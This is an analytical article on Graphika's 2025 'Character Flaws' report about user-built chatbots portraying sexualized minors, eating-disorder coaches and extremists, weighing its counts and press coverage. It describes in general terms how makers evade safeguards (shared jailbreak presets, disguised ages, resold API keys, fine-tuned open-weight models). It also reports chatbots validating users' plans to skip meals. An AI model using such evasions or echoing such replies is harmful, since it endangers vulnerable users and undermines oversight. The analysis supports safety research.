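# Graphika's "Character Flaws" report on harmful character chatbots (2025)

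## What are character chatbots, and what was known about their misuse before 2025?

Graphika's *Character Flaws* studies chatbots that ordinary users build to portray sexualized minors, encourage eating disorders or self-harm, or voice violent extremism. The company published the report, by analysts Cristina López G., Daniel Siegel and Erin McAweeney, on 5 March 2025. Mashable, Fast Company and the security news site CyberScoop had covered it by the next day, mainly because it counted more than 10,000 chatbots presented as sexualized minors.

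John Kelly, a computational social scientist, founded Graphika in 2013. According to Graphika's *Our Story*, the firm grew out of his research on mapping communities of bloggers, and it still studies who is connected to whom online as much as what they post. It sells the results to customers that include trust-and-safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse on a platform. Its product page for these teams, *Trust & Safety Intelligence*, offers help in identifying coordinated actors and deciding where to enforce rules first. A Graphika blog post (2025) that collected press coverage of *Character Flaws* also advertised a subscription feed on harms from generative AI.

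Graphika therefore gains when platforms believe the problem is large. It may also have reasons to stay on good terms with some of the companies it writes about. Its home page, *Navigate the Digital World with ATLAS*, lists Google and Meta among the organisations that trust it, and *Character Flaws* names Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama among the models open to misuse. Both interests are good reasons to look closely at how the analysts searched and counted, though neither makes a finding wrong.

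### How a character chatbot works

A character chatbot plays a named persona with its own personality, backstory and way of speaking. People make, share and talk to these chatbots on character platforms. For example, a user might create Edda Marsh, a retired lighthouse keeper who loves storms, mistrusts steamships and answers most questions with a story about the sea.

Edda's maker doesn't need to know how to program. He fills in a form to create a character card, a short file or page that describes the persona. According to 404 Media's *DIY Chatbots Unleash Large Language Models’ Repressed Sexuality*, most cards contain a paragraph of description, a few sample messages and an opening greeting. Character.AI requires only a name and a greeting, and makes each new character public by default, according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, a study of the site by Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026).

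When a visitor opens a chat with Edda, the software places the text of her card before the conversation and sends both to the underlying large language model, which produces her replies. If the visitor asks whether it will rain, the model receives Edda's description, sample messages and greeting, along with the question. It continues the text in the way that best fits what came before, so it answers in Edda's voice. The software displays the answer and adds it to the record of the conversation. Because the model keeps no memory between turns, the software sends the card and the record again with the next message.

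The card changes the model's input but not the model itself. One card can therefore run on many models, and a model that plays Edda will play a school shooter if given a different card, unless something stops it. This is also why someone who doesn't understand the technology can release a new persona within minutes, a speed that worried Graphika's analysts.

*Character Flaws* covers five platforms. Character.AI hosts both the characters and the chats, and has more than 20 million active users and 18 million characters, according to Kieserman and colleagues. SpicyChat, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI also let visitors chat on the site with characters other people made, and JanitorAI's role-play is more explicit. Chub AI is mainly a catalogue of character cards, many of which users can download and run elsewhere, but it also has a chat service. In CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies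 and sexualized minors*, Siegel says that many companies in this business are small start-ups still working out how to handle abuse, and that their moderation and their incentive to moderate vary widely.

### Where a safeguard can sit

A platform can reject a character card when the maker submits it, take it down after a complaint, or block searches for certain words. Character.AI checks new characters against a list of forbidden words, but the check doesn't catch everything. Kieserman and colleagues came across a character whose description called him a paedophile, reported it, and found it still on the site several months later.

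A platform can also filter the messages that pass between the visitor and the model. This catches things that a catalogue check cannot, because a card as innocent as Edda's doesn't show where a visitor will steer the conversation. 404 Media's reporter found that a sexual message on Character.AI brought back an error notice instead of a reply.

The last safeguard is in the model. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, so a model may refuse to play a scene even when the platform has let the card and the message through. This protection is strongest in proprietary models, which their developers host and control, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Other software reaches such a model through an API key, a code tied to a customer account, so the developer can see how customers use the model and can close the accounts of those who break the rules. Users do get past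 the training with jailbreaks, texts written to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse, but the developer can respond by retraining the model or banning the user.

Open-weight models remove that last safeguard, because anyone can download the model's files, alter them and run them on their own equipment. The model may come with some training to refuse, but further training can remove it, and Graphika notes in its glossary that jailbreaks are then unnecessary. No developer monitors the conversation or can close the user's account. If the user also runs the chat on a private computer, there is no platform filter either, and only the catalogue that supplied the character card can still exercise any control.

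### What people mostly make

Most characters that users build are more like Edda than like the subjects of *Character Flaws*. The widest survey from the same months is Lee and Joseph's *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (2025). Between July 2024 and January 2025, they collected just over 3 million characters. They started with makers whose work appeared on the site's front page, moved on to the accounts those makers followed, and repeated this with each new set of accounts, taking up to five characters at random from each maker. They analyzed 2,135,118 greetings in English.

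Fan fiction takes up much of the site. 25.5% of the characters belonged to a fandom under a strict test, which required a full name or at least two names from the same fictional world or fan community, and 53.8% did under a loose test that accepted any one matching name. Animated series, including Japanese anime, accounted for 39% of the chats with fandom characters, and video games for another 17%. Lee and Joseph then masked the names and looked for recurring plots. They found difficult boyfriends and husbands, shy school romances, arranged marriages, characters who act as therapists, and scenes in which the user comes out as transgender or receives comfort as an autistic person. Human readers judged the user less powerful than the other characters in 42.8% of their ratings and more powerful in 16.8%. Kieserman and colleagues, who read 2,468 characters from a later and larger collection,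 also found a lot of intimate role-play with dominant male characters, much of it violent or based on unequal power.

One recurring plot, in which someone catches the user self-harming and offers comfort, bears directly on Graphika's subject. Lee and Joseph call this plot possibly alarming, but it differs from a persona that encourages the user to self-harm. A search by topic alone would return both.

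They judge that a significant majority of the site appears to be fairly benign fan fiction, but this is an informed impression, since they did not sort the greetings into harmful and harmless. They note that the sample holds only public characters and probably leans towards popular and active makers. A fault in the collecting software also made them lose nearly all of the 193,570 characters with long greetings. The most important limit is that the study contains no conversations. A greeting shows how a maker wanted a story to begin, but they could not tell from it what happened next or how anyone was affected.

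The number of harmful characters is a poor guide to how many people talk to them, because use is very uneven. In the sample, 1.6% of characters accounted for more than 80% of all interactions, while the median character had 373. Character.AI forbids sexual content, so its mix of characters is not representative of those on Chub AI or JanitorAI, which developed partly because of that rule.

### From Character.AI's launch to the lawsuits of 2024

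Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built conversational models at Google, which declined to release them publicly. They left in November 2021 and founded Character.AI, according to the 2024 complaint against the company in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The site opened in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, and logged hundreds of thousands of exchanges within three weeks, according to The Spokesman-Review's *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*. Shazeer said at the time that he loved presenting language models "in a very raw form".

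Sexual content was an exception, because Character.AI's terms barred obscene and pornographic material and its filter enforced the ban. 404 Media attributed this to the company's investors and its place in the mobile app stores. The Decoder's *Unicorn startup Character AI struggles with waifus and copyrights* described strong user support for removing the filter and one protester who turned up outside Shazeer's home.

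Chub AI's founder, who goes by the pseudonym Lore, told the business magazine Fortune that he started the site because Character.AI would not allow certain things. Fortune's article of 8 January 2024, *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions* (Weiss and Sternlicht, 2024), is the fullest account of the business before Graphika's. Chub AI opened in March 2023 as a place to upload and try out scenarios, and made little money. In July it added a chat service that ran on Llama 2, Meta's new open-weight model, with subscriptions from $5 a month. By the time of the article, Lore claimed more than $1 million in annualized revenue.

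Llama was also important to uncensored chatbots other than Chub AI. Weiss and Sternlicht interviewed 18 developers and founders, and most of those building uncensored chatbots said Meta's models had been integral to their work. One reason is that a company that controls access to its model can cut off a platform. JanitorAI relied on OpenAI's models until OpenAI sent it a cease-and-desist letter in 2023, after which its administrators had to host their own model, 404 Media reported. Meta's licence for Llama 2 prohibited child exploitation. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company could revoke licences and report offenders to the police, but gave no example of Meta doing so.

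Fortune's main finding was about what Graphika would later call sexualized minor personas, chatbots that portray a character under 18 in sexual role-play. Weiss and Sternlicht reported more than 500 such scenarios on Chub AI and wrote that they were the most popular kind on the site. They did not explain how they counted, so the figure is a poor baseline for measuring later growth. They also found it easy to start similar role-play on several other services, including JanitorAI, whose terms forbade it. The founders of those other services said they had guardrails or were planning them.

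Chub AI's founder said he moderated only the pictures that advertised the role-play, not the text that drove it. The reporters still often found sexually explicit drawings among those pictures, some of child characters. He compared his site to Archive of Our Own, a volunteer-run fan fiction library that has faced complaints about disturbing stories for many years. He called his users' tastes disappointing but unsurprising, and argued that such material does good if it satisfies people without involving a real child.

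Chub AI partly resembles a library, in that it catalogues cards written by users. Unlike a finished story, though, a card prompts a model to write new scenes in response to whatever the visitor types. Chub AI had also been selling access to such a model since July 2023, so it did much more than host other people's work.

In 2024 attention moved to Character.AI and to users who were themselves children. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. In his last weeks he had talked intensively with a chatbot that played a character from a television series. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google on 22 October. Her complaint alleges that the company designed a dangerous product, aimed it at minors and failed to warn their parents. ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself* reported a further allegation that the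 chatbot encouraged him in their final exchange. The complaint treats Character.AI as the producer of what its characters say and bases its claims on the company's own conduct, rejecting any defence like the one Chub AI's founder had offered. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered the allegations.

Other cases followed within weeks. Gizmodo reported on Character.AI chatbots that imitated school shooters, and Fast Company found others that promoted anorexia. In December, two Texas families sued the company, and one alleged that a chatbot had introduced their 17-year-old son to self-harm. Earlier, in August, Google had rehired Character.AI's founders in a $2.7 billion deal. According to Garcia's complaint, the company then stopped building its own models and turned to open-weight ones such as Llama.

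Graphika's analysts presented "Character Flaws" as a response to this piecemeal evidence. They wrote that public discussion of harm from chatbots had dealt mostly with false statements and biased training data, and that discussion of character chatbots had dealt with individual cases. They set out to categorize the harmful characters, describe the communities that make them and record the methods those communities share. Their claim of novelty is largely fair. Fortune had already published a figure for one category on one site, and both Fortune and 404 Media had interviewed people who build chatbots or run the platforms, but nobody had yet searched for several kinds of harmful character across the main platforms at once and traced them back to the groups that produced them.

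## How did Graphika look for harmful chatbots, and what did it find?

For *Character Flaws*, Graphika searched five character platforms for harmful characters and based its counts on the results. It also read the forums and social networks where people discuss making such characters, and learned from them who the makers are and how they work.

### Searching the platforms and reading the forums

Graphika chose the five platforms because they were among the most prominent sites of their kind, according to public traffic figures. Its analysts searched for characters that were active on 31 January 2025, using terms suited to each platform and to each of their three categories. They also read the cards of child characters and learned which words makers use to state or hint at a character's age. They describe many of these words but don't publish the full set of searches or say how many of the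 results they opened and read.

To study the chatbots' makers, Graphika collected posts from eight Reddit discussion boards, or subreddits. From each board it took the 20,000 posts with the most engagement between 1 August 2024 and 29 January 2025. Software then grouped these posts, up to 160,000 in total, by similar meaning. The groups fell into five themes. Two of them, recommendations of platforms with fewer restrictions and advice on getting past filters, bear directly on misuse. The other three are the boards' own customs and disputes, help with building and repairing characters, and general talk about AI. Because Graphika selected posts by engagement, the themes show what drew attention on these boards, which may differ from what most members do.

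For eating disorders and self-harm, Graphika used a map of accounts on X. Its analysts started with accounts that turned up in keyword searches, and software then grouped the accounts by whom they follow. Each account is a dot, larger if more of the other accounts follow it, and accounts with many connections in common sit close together. The analysts looked through these accounts for posts and links about making chatbots. This is a good way to learn whether an existing community has taken up a new tool, but it can't show what share of all chatbot makers come from that community, since everyone on the map was included because of an interest in eating disorders or self-harm.

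Graphika also read archived threads from the anonymous message board 4chan and conversations on public servers of the chat service Discord. It used only publicly available material, so the study did not cover private groups.

The analysts talked to some of the eating-disorder characters and quoted the replies, but they did not talk to any of the sexualized minor personas. They give no reason, but a conversation would have produced the material they were investigating. Their findings about these personas therefore rest on the character cards, users' comments on them and the platforms' chat counts. A card is weaker evidence than a conversation because the underlying model might refuse to play the scene.

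Some evidence suggests that the cards often work as intended. The analysts report that Chub AI's repository of saved conversations contained at least 500 transcripts of minor personas in sexual scenarios. But users share such transcripts partly to show off their successes, so failed attempts are unlikely to appear there.

### Sexualized minor personas

On Chub AI, the analysts found 7,140 chatbots labeled as sexualized girls. They found around 4,000 more labeled as underage characters, which they describe as able to take part in explicit or implied child abuse scenarios. On the other four platforms, they found "over 100 instances" of either personas of minors or role-play scenarios that include minors. The wording is slightly ambiguous, but this is probably the total for all four platforms.

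The cards present the children as the user's relatives, as pupils or as victims of grooming, and some give ages as low as five. Others use children from well-known books and films, or portray real people at a younger age. Some include a story that excuses the abuse, which the analysts suspect helps users feel justified. Several cards on Chub AI recommend proprietary models for the scenario, including one of OpenAI's. Graphika doesn't say how many cards do this, and the analysts couldn't check whether the models complied because they had no conversations to examine.

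Chat counters give some idea of how much the characters are used. Five Chub AI cards shown in the report had between 20,000 and 109,000 chats each, about 267,000 in total. One JanitorAI scenario that the analysts put in the same category had 4.5 million. Platforms may count chats differently, but a gap that large suggests that a site with few such characters can still account for much of the activity. The JanitorAI card is less clear-cut than the others, because its characters are part animal and the visible description gives no age.

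### Eating-disorder and self-harm characters

Graphika describes the kinds of character it found in this category but gives no total. It found them mostly on Character.AI, which was also the platform users on X and Tumblr discussed most.

A supportive "buddy" claims to share the user's illness and praises the behaviour that goes with it. It recognises the community's slang without explanation. When an analyst claimed to be fasting, one of these characters cheerfully replied that it was fasting too. A "coach" humiliates the user with orders and insults as a form of discipline, and some related characters insult users on request. Other characters make the behaviour part of a story, such as a romance in which a boyfriend encourages the user not to eat.

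The self-harm characters vary more. Some begin by talking about their own self-harm and don't immediately encourage the user to do the same, while others open with a scene in which the character and the user self-harm together. The analysts also mention scenarios in which a celebrity discovers the user self-harming, which resemble the comforting plot that Lee and Joseph found on Character.AI. Anyone counting this category would have to decide which of these scenes are harmful, and *Character Flaws* gives no rule for this.

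One of the coaches had more than 3,000 chats, another had more than 5,000, and one of the insulting characters had more than 15,000. The coaches had more chats than a typical Character.AI chatbot but far fewer than the most popular ones. The median was 796 in a random sample of 1,000 of the site's chatbots that Kieserman and colleagues drew a few months later, and about 28.8 million in their sample of the most popular.

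It isn't clear what the counter measures. Kieserman and colleagues treat it as the number of messages exchanged, while Lee and Joseph treat it as the number of separate chats. If it counts messages, thirty people who each exchanged a hundred would bring the count to 3,000.

The missing total matters less because the analysts also "easily" got general-purpose chatbots to talk like a coach. Even if a platform deleted every coach character, this kind of talk would not be hard to find.

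### Extremist characters

To find chatbots related to violent extremism, the analysts entered a sample of keywords into the search engines of all five platforms. Every platform had chatbots that impersonated real extremists, but the analysts found no more than 50 violent extremism characters on any one platform, or at most 250 in total.

The characters have little in common beyond their subject. Six, spread across the platforms, impersonated the same Nazi leader and repeated his views in a similar style to his. Close to a dozen portrayed a man accused of killing a health-insurance executive. Searches for racist and antisemitic slurs turned up another dozen characters, caricatures of Black or Jewish people seemingly made for users to abuse. Several others portrayed mass shooters, most of them apparently for erotic roleplay, with the killings as backstory. Few of these characters seem intended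 to win converts to an ideology.

Graphika compares the ceiling of 50 with "tens or hundreds of thousands" of user-made chatbots per platform. That total is much too low for Character.AI, since Lee and Joseph's sample alone held about 3 million characters. Fifty out of 3 million is one in 60,000, though the true share may be higher because a sample of keywords will miss some characters and makers often change the spelling of a notorious name. Graphika's conclusion that such characters are a very small part of these sites still looks safe, and the larger total strengthens it.

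### How firm is the figure of 10,000?

The best-known figure in *Character Flaws* is its count of over 10,000 chatbots that makers had directly labelled as sexualized minors or that engaged in role-play with such characters. The published counts add up to 11,240 if the four smaller results are taken as 100 in total, and 11,140 of these chatbots (99%) were on Chub AI. The figure therefore describes Chub AI almost entirely, although it often appears beside the names of all five sites.

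The sum is also correct only if no chatbot has both Chub AI labels. Some probably do, because makers can put several labels on a card and these two describe much the same thing. Each chatbot with both labels lowers the total by one. If 1,240 chatbots have both, a little under a third of the smaller group, the total is exactly 10,000, and any further overlap brings it below that. If the whole smaller group has both, there are 7,240 distinct chatbots. The analysts may have removed the duplicates before they wrote "over 10,000", but they don't say so. "More than 7,000" is therefore reliable, but "over 10,000" is probable at best.

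The report also gives no rule for deciding what to count. A labeled card might contain nothing sexual, or its maker might use the word loosely for a youthful adult. The usual check is to have two people classify the same sample separately and to publish how closely they agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kieserman and colleagues reported 0.82 for their themes. Lee and Joseph reported 0.68 for the harder task of matching greetings to plots, and found that people agreed with their software's choice of plot only 69% of the time. Graphika published no comparable test, so its error rate is unknown.

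The analysts also don't say how many characters Chub AI had in total, so we can't tell what share of them the 11,000 made up. They don't say how many people made the characters or talked to them, either. On Character.AI, Lee and Joseph found that the median user had made two characters, while the ten most-followed makers had each made between 100 and 700. If Chub AI is similar, a fairly small group could have produced most of the 11,000.

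Searching by label is still a reasonable method, because the label is the maker's own description and the analysts didn't have to guess what a drawing or a vague sentence implied. The search also takes little effort, and the platform's staff could have run it themselves. Thousands of these characters were openly labelled in a public catalogue, which is a serious failure of moderation whether the number is 7,000 or 11,000.

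The same method can also undercount. Some platforms block searches for certain words, so an empty results page doesn't prove that the characters are absent. Makers describe child characters as adults, hint at age through family or school, or write in another language. On Character.AI, makers can keep a character private or unlisted, and Kieserman and colleagues note that unlisted characters don't appear in the site's search. A search for stated ages would also miss most characters, because only 16% of the descriptions in their random sample gave an age. Of those, 28% included a character between 13 and 17, but that figure covers ordinary school stories as well as abuse.

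These gaps affect the platforms unequally. Makers have good reason to label their characters on a site that tolerates the label, because it helps visitors find them, but on a site that forbids the subject, an honest label risks deletion. The difference between 11,140 characters on Chub AI and about 100 on the other four platforms combined therefore reflects how openly makers label their characters as well as how many they make. The smaller number is best read as a minimum, so the counts don't show that Chub AI had a hundred times as many.

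A crawl like Lee and Joseph's, which doesn't depend on search words, would find many of the characters that lack telltale labels. Someone would still have to classify them, and the crawl would miss private characters.

### How the figure changed in retelling

Like Graphika, CyberScoop reported at least 10,000 chatbots with sexualized minor personas. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm linked to AI, based its *Incident 975* entry solely on CyberScoop's article, but the entry's title refers to at least 10,000 chatbots promoting "Eating Disorders, Self-Harm, and Sexualized Minors". Readers would assume that the number covers all three categories, but Graphika published no count for the first two. The entry also describes the chatbots as drawing on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whereas Graphika wrote only that some of them advertised this.

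Mashable reported a larger number in its article of 5 March, which also appears on another site as Creative Collaboration's *Harmful AI character chatbots are proliferating online, spurred by online communities* (2025). The article says that the study found "tens of thousands of potentially dangerous roleplay bots". The published counts don't support this. They add up to less than 11,500, even assuming no overlap on Chub AI and 50 extremist characters on every platform. Reaching 20,000 would take more than 8,500 eating-disorder and self-harm characters, which nobody had counted. The phrase may come from Graphika's estimate of how many chatbots of every kind a platform holds. Further down, the article gives the correct figure of more than 10,000 for sexualized minors, but it also says that platforms hosted 50 extremist chatbots "on average", whereas Graphika had given 50 as the maximum.

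The larger number spread, and Graphika quoted it without correction in a round-up of press coverage, although the next paragraph gave the figure of more than 10,000. It also appears in an automatically generated note in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spark Concerns Over Teen Safety and Mental Health* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor. The note describes the chatbots as "actively in use", which the counts alone could not establish. The same entry lists a Fast Company headline about "thousands of pedophiles" using such chatbots. Graphika's analysts had counted characters; they had not estimated the number of users or diagnosed any of them.

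Graphika's own wording also became less precise. Thirteen days after publication, Graphika's *Infographic* (2025) described the 10,000 chatbots as sexualized minors "or engaging in harmful role-play", which could mean almost anything in the study. Graphika also said there that harmful personas were "on the rise". They may well have been, but the analysts had counted them only once, and Fortune's earlier count can't be used to show an increase.

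## Who builds these chatbots, and what harm can they do?

Several separate groups build harmful characters, and they differ mainly in whether they existed before large language models became popular. Graphika found that eating-disorder and self-harm communities had well-established networks long before then, most active on X and Tumblr. So did the true-crime fandom devoted to serial killers and mass murderers. For both, making characters is another way to pursue an interest they already shared. People who used to post images and videos that shame others into not eating can now build a character that does it in conversation.

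The makers of extreme sexual characters, including sexualized minor personas, had no existing network to start from. They gathered anonymously on 4chan, Discord servers and specialized subreddits because they wanted chatbots for erotic role-play and needed to learn how to get past the safeguards. Individuals without a community seemed to make the characters that voice extremist ideology or hate speech for no sexual purpose.

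CyberScoop blurred this distinction by writing that all the groups had existed long before large language models. It also cited the eating-disorder and self-harm communities as an example of people who trade API keys, which Graphika described only among the sexual role-play groups. CyberScoop was right that the interests are older than chatbots. Makers of child characters borrow vocabulary from sexual comics and warning labels from fan fiction. But their groups are new, and this affects what a platform can do about them. A social network that already monitors eating-disorder accounts can look there for links to characters, but monitoring a community won't reveal someone who works alone.

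### How a few experts equip everyone else

Every community that Graphika studied had some members with advanced technical skills, who could run altered open-weight models on their own machines or jailbreak proprietary ones. Many others said they were beginners. The experts share their work in a form that anyone can use, which makes the difference in skill matter less. An expert can write a jailbreak once and save it with other settings in a file called a preset. A beginner can load the preset without understanding it, and the chat software then adds the preset's text to every message, much as it adds the character card.

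Members also write guides, rank new models by how well they handle role-play, and share saved conversations as demonstrations. They keep much of this on outside sites because some 4chan boards delete inactive threads.

Competitions and commissions add to the supply of characters. 4chan users hold weekly contests for the best character on a set theme, and one theme in 2024 led entrants to create child characters in incest scenarios. Graphika dates the first contests to 2021, before Character.AI opened, so either the contests began with older software or the date is wrong. Some skilled makers take orders for custom characters, so people can get one without building it themselves. Others poll their followers about what to build next.

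The communities use different methods to evade different safeguards. Disguising a character's age or respelling a notorious name gets a card past the platform's checks, and a false adult age can also mislead the underlying model. Shared jailbreaks overcome the model's training to refuse. Resold API keys make bans less effective, because the developer bans the account's owner rather than the person chatting. Sometimes a character gets past the platform's checks without a disguise. Kieserman and colleagues found the character openly described as a paedophile and concluded that Character.AI enforced its keyword filter inconsistently, though a single case can't show how often the filter fails.

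### What the makers disagree about

On Reddit, members of the sexual role-play community agreed that people under 18 should stay off platforms with explicit material. Graphika describes this as a consensus that minors are a liability, and thinks that reports of stricter moderation at Character.AI after Sewell Setzer's death influenced the discussion. The agreement may owe as much to self-interest as to concern for children, since users who want fewer restrictions have reason to exclude minors if their presence leads to stricter moderation.

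Reddit and 4chan users were divided over chatbot personas that sexualize minors. Some Reddit members thought these personas went too far, while contributors to 4chan's technology board, who had for years discussed making them, showed little concern. Graphika doesn't say how many people took each side.

Other evidence suggests that Reddit users don't always object. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) examined how people on forums about companion chatbots in 2022 and 2023 responded when someone posted a harmful reply from a chatbot. The most common theme was humour and entertainment, which made up over a quarter of the topics. When one user shared a chatbot's sexual fantasy about a minor, the most popular responses were enthusiastic. These were partly different forums at an earlier date, and people may joke about something they wouldn't defend, but communities that respond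 this way are unlikely to police themselves.

Members of the eating-disorder communities disagree about whether it is acceptable to use contempt for fat people to discourage eating. Some characters are advertised as doing this.

### Do sexualized minor personas lead to abuse or divert people from it?

Graphika measured how many harmful characters people could find but didn't study what happened to those who used them, so its claims about harm need evidence from elsewhere. It writes that sexual role-play with child characters can be a gateway to illegal content, including child sexual abuse material, but cites only "past Graphika research", which it doesn't name or describe. CyberScoop made the stronger claim that academic research had shown that virtual abuse material leads to escalation, but it didn't name a study either.

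Some people argue the opposite, that a fictional outlet could keep potential offenders away from real children. Jacob Appel, director of ethics education in psychiatry at Mount Sinai, told Weiss and Sternlicht that he would be reluctant to regulate sexual chatbots for this reason, though he thought it too soon for firm conclusions. In the same article, the criminologist Paul Bleakley worried that child characters would lower the barrier to actual abuse. Arvind Narayanan, who directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, pointed out that companies can tune a sexual chatbot to be addictive. This is a problem for the argument that chatbots could serve as a safe outlet, because a company that profits from use has little reason to help its customers need the product less.

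Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) set out the gateway argument in detail in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, although they were writing about images and video. They suggest that some people may move from legal pornography to increasingly extreme material. Others, who are attracted to children but have held back out of conscience or fear of the law, may try synthetic material because it seems safe and then lose their inhibitions. As evidence, they cite a survey of people who used abuse material, in which heavier use and more extreme content were associated with a greater likelihood of seeking contact with children.

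That survey can't show whether using these chatbots leads people to attempt contact with children. Its respondents were already using abuse material, and a stronger interest in children could explain both the heavier use and the attempts at contact. Several of the other harms that Ó Ciardha and colleagues list, such as the presence of real abuse pictures in a model's training data, also depend on images and so don't apply to a written scene about an invented child.

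A character site can also show visitors illegal images directly. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove abuse imagery, reported in *‘Disturbing’ AI-generated child sexual abuse images found on hidden chatbot website* that its analysts had found AI-generated abuse images on a site whose chatbots simulated abuse fantasies. This is good evidence that role-play sites can expose visitors to illegal material, but it doesn't show how common such sites are or whether the role-play itself changes anyone's behaviour.

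Research on fictional sexual material is closer to the case of chatbots because it includes written stories. Lievesley, Harper and colleagues (2023) reviewed this research in *Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children* and found very little data. They write that, in theory, the material could heighten arousal and encourage the belief that abuse is acceptable, or it could provide release and make a person less likely to seek out a child. Their best evidence for the second possibility was a study of people attracted to children, in which those who owned childlike sex dolls expressed less inclination to abuse than those who didn't. But the owners had chosen to buy the dolls, so the groups may have differed from the start, and people may not answer such questions honestly.

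Lievesley and Harper (2026) later surveyed two groups of people attracted to children, one of 265 and the other of 733, for *Understanding the use of child-related sexual fantasy and fictional sexual materials*. In the larger group, use of fictional material depicting children was associated with greater self-reported willingness to offend, but not after they accounted for other factors. Permissive attitudes to sex between adults and children were associated with greater willingness, and sexual satisfaction was associated with less.

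The result weakens the case that the material itself raises the risk. It doesn't support diversion either, since diversion should make users less willing to offend than non-users. However, if fictional material makes people's attitudes more permissive, as the gateway argument holds, then adjusting for attitudes removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for. A study that followed people over time could show whether the material or the attitudes came first. Until then, both the gateway claim and the claim that these characters protect children are plausible but unproven.

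### Praise, insults and eating disorders

Graphika argues that both the praise from eating-disorder buddies and the insults from eating-disorder coaches reinforce the user's behaviour. Its analysts think the characters also meet a social need, because members of eating-disorder communities often say they joined to feel less alone.

Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, told CyberScoop that teenagers with these illnesses crave validation, partly because malnourishment can affect a developing brain. She warned that a supportive chatbot, now available around the clock, can amplify a person's most destructive urges. Clinicians consulted for *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) said that adolescents and young adults with eating disorders were already using chatbots for guidance. Patients who see the disorder as part of their identity often avoid treatment, and the clinicians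 thought that these patients might look for AI support that doesn't challenge them.

For *From Symptoms to Systems*, Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates and sorted the risks of generative AI into seven categories. They concluded that existing safeguards tend to miss subtle signs that a specialist would recognise. According to *Safer for Whom?* (2026), the seven categories include encouraging disordered behaviour and helping users hide symptoms. *Safer for Whom?* also identifies sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with users, as a reason even ordinary assistants can confirm a harmful belief.

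These are expert judgements about what could go wrong, and few studies have looked at actual users. *Private Yet Social* (2024) observed 26 people with eating disorders who used a chatbot for 10 days. They felt empowered in their recovery and valued being able to discuss their experiences with it. But the researchers designed this chatbot to support recovery, almost the opposite of what an anorexia coach does. The study is a reason to take the coaches seriously because it shows that people with eating disorders will confide in a chatbot, but it can't show how a coach affects them.

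### How chatbots reply when a user is at risk

Because researchers can't ethically expose vulnerable people to harmful characters, some have used simulated users. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) created nine fictional people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, eating disorders or an incel identity. (Incels are men in an online subculture that blames women for their lack of a partner.) A language model played each person in conversation with Replika, a popular companion app, and steered the chat towards risky subjects.

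Juneja and Lomidze collected 1,674 exchanges and classed 15.2% of Replika's replies as harmful. The figure was 26.6% for simulated users with eating disorders, and between 43.8% and 62.5% in the four scenarios that dealt directly with their illness. The harmful replies were rarely openly hostile. About nine in ten of Replika's replies were supportive or echoed what the user had said, which became dangerous when the user was planning something harmful. For example, when one simulated user felt guilty about eating and planned not to eat the next day, Replika promised to support the plan.

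When Juneja and Lomidze ran the same simulated users and scenarios on Character.AI, 35.7% of 1,586 replies were classed as harmful, a higher share than on Replika. The pattern was similar: when a user was planning something harmful, replies that were supportive or echoed the plan were harmful 60.3% of the time. They conclude that uncritical support is probably a weakness of companion apps in general, not just Replika. But they tested companion apps, not characters built to do harm, so the study doesn't show how a coach or an extremist character would behave.

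The percentages are approximate. GPT-5 classified replies as harmful or harmless, and its labels matched human labels in 86.8% of the 250 Replika exchanges that the researchers checked. If about 15% of those exchanges were harmful, as in the full set, labeling every reply harmless would have matched the human labels about 85% of the time. The simulated users also raised dangerous subjects on purpose, so the figures don't describe ordinary use.

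Real conversations show a similar pattern. Chu and colleagues analyzed more than 30,000 chat screenshots posted on Reddit. When a user wrote something strongly sexual or violent, the chatbot played along about 60% to 70% of the time and refused or deflected in fewer than 10% of cases. It refused somewhat more often when the subject was self-harm. These figures are also rough, because the software's labels for the replies matched those of human readers only 61.3% of the time. People also tend to post their strangest conversations, and the chats came from 2022 and 2023 models, which are now old.

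Children take part in such conversations too. In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026) used a parental monitoring app to record what 3,363 American children and teenagers typed into AI apps between January and September 2025. They grouped the messages into records, each covering one child's use of one app on one day. Sexual role-play appeared in 15% of the records and violence in 15%, with some overlap, and both were relatively more common among younger users. Heavy users contributed more records, so these figures are not percentages of children. The researchers saw only the children's side of the conversations and did not measure how the conversations affected them.

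### Extremist characters

The evidence of harm is weakest for extremist characters. Graphika writes that attachment to a character who justifies violence can influence how users see real violence, and that characters based on racist stereotypes can help marginalize real people. It cites no research for either claim. Even the popularity of a mass-shooter character would be little evidence of an ideology's appeal, because most such characters were apparently made for erotic role-play.

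The closest experimental evidence comes from Juneja and Lomidze's study, which included a simulated incel who talked to Replika. The chatbot sometimes agreed with his resentment of women, and 31.2% of its replies were harmful when he described violent fantasies. But that percentage matches five replies out of 16, so the sample may have been small, and Replika was acting as a general companion, not an extremist character. The test also shows only what a real user might read, not whether it would radicalize him.

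Organised groups may come to use chatbots differently from the individuals behind the characters in "Character Flaws". Reuters has reported on separate Graphika research showing that Islamic State supporters were experimenting with AI chatbots to reach new audiences. This is evidence that they tried to spread propaganda, but not that the chatbots have persuaded anyone.

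## What did platforms, regulators and lawmakers do, and what part did the report play?

The five platforms and the companies whose models *Character Flaws* names do not appear to have responded to it publicly. Neither the report nor the articles by CyberScoop and Mashable, which Creative Collaboration reposted, include company comments. The report gives lawmakers evidence but makes no policy recommendations.

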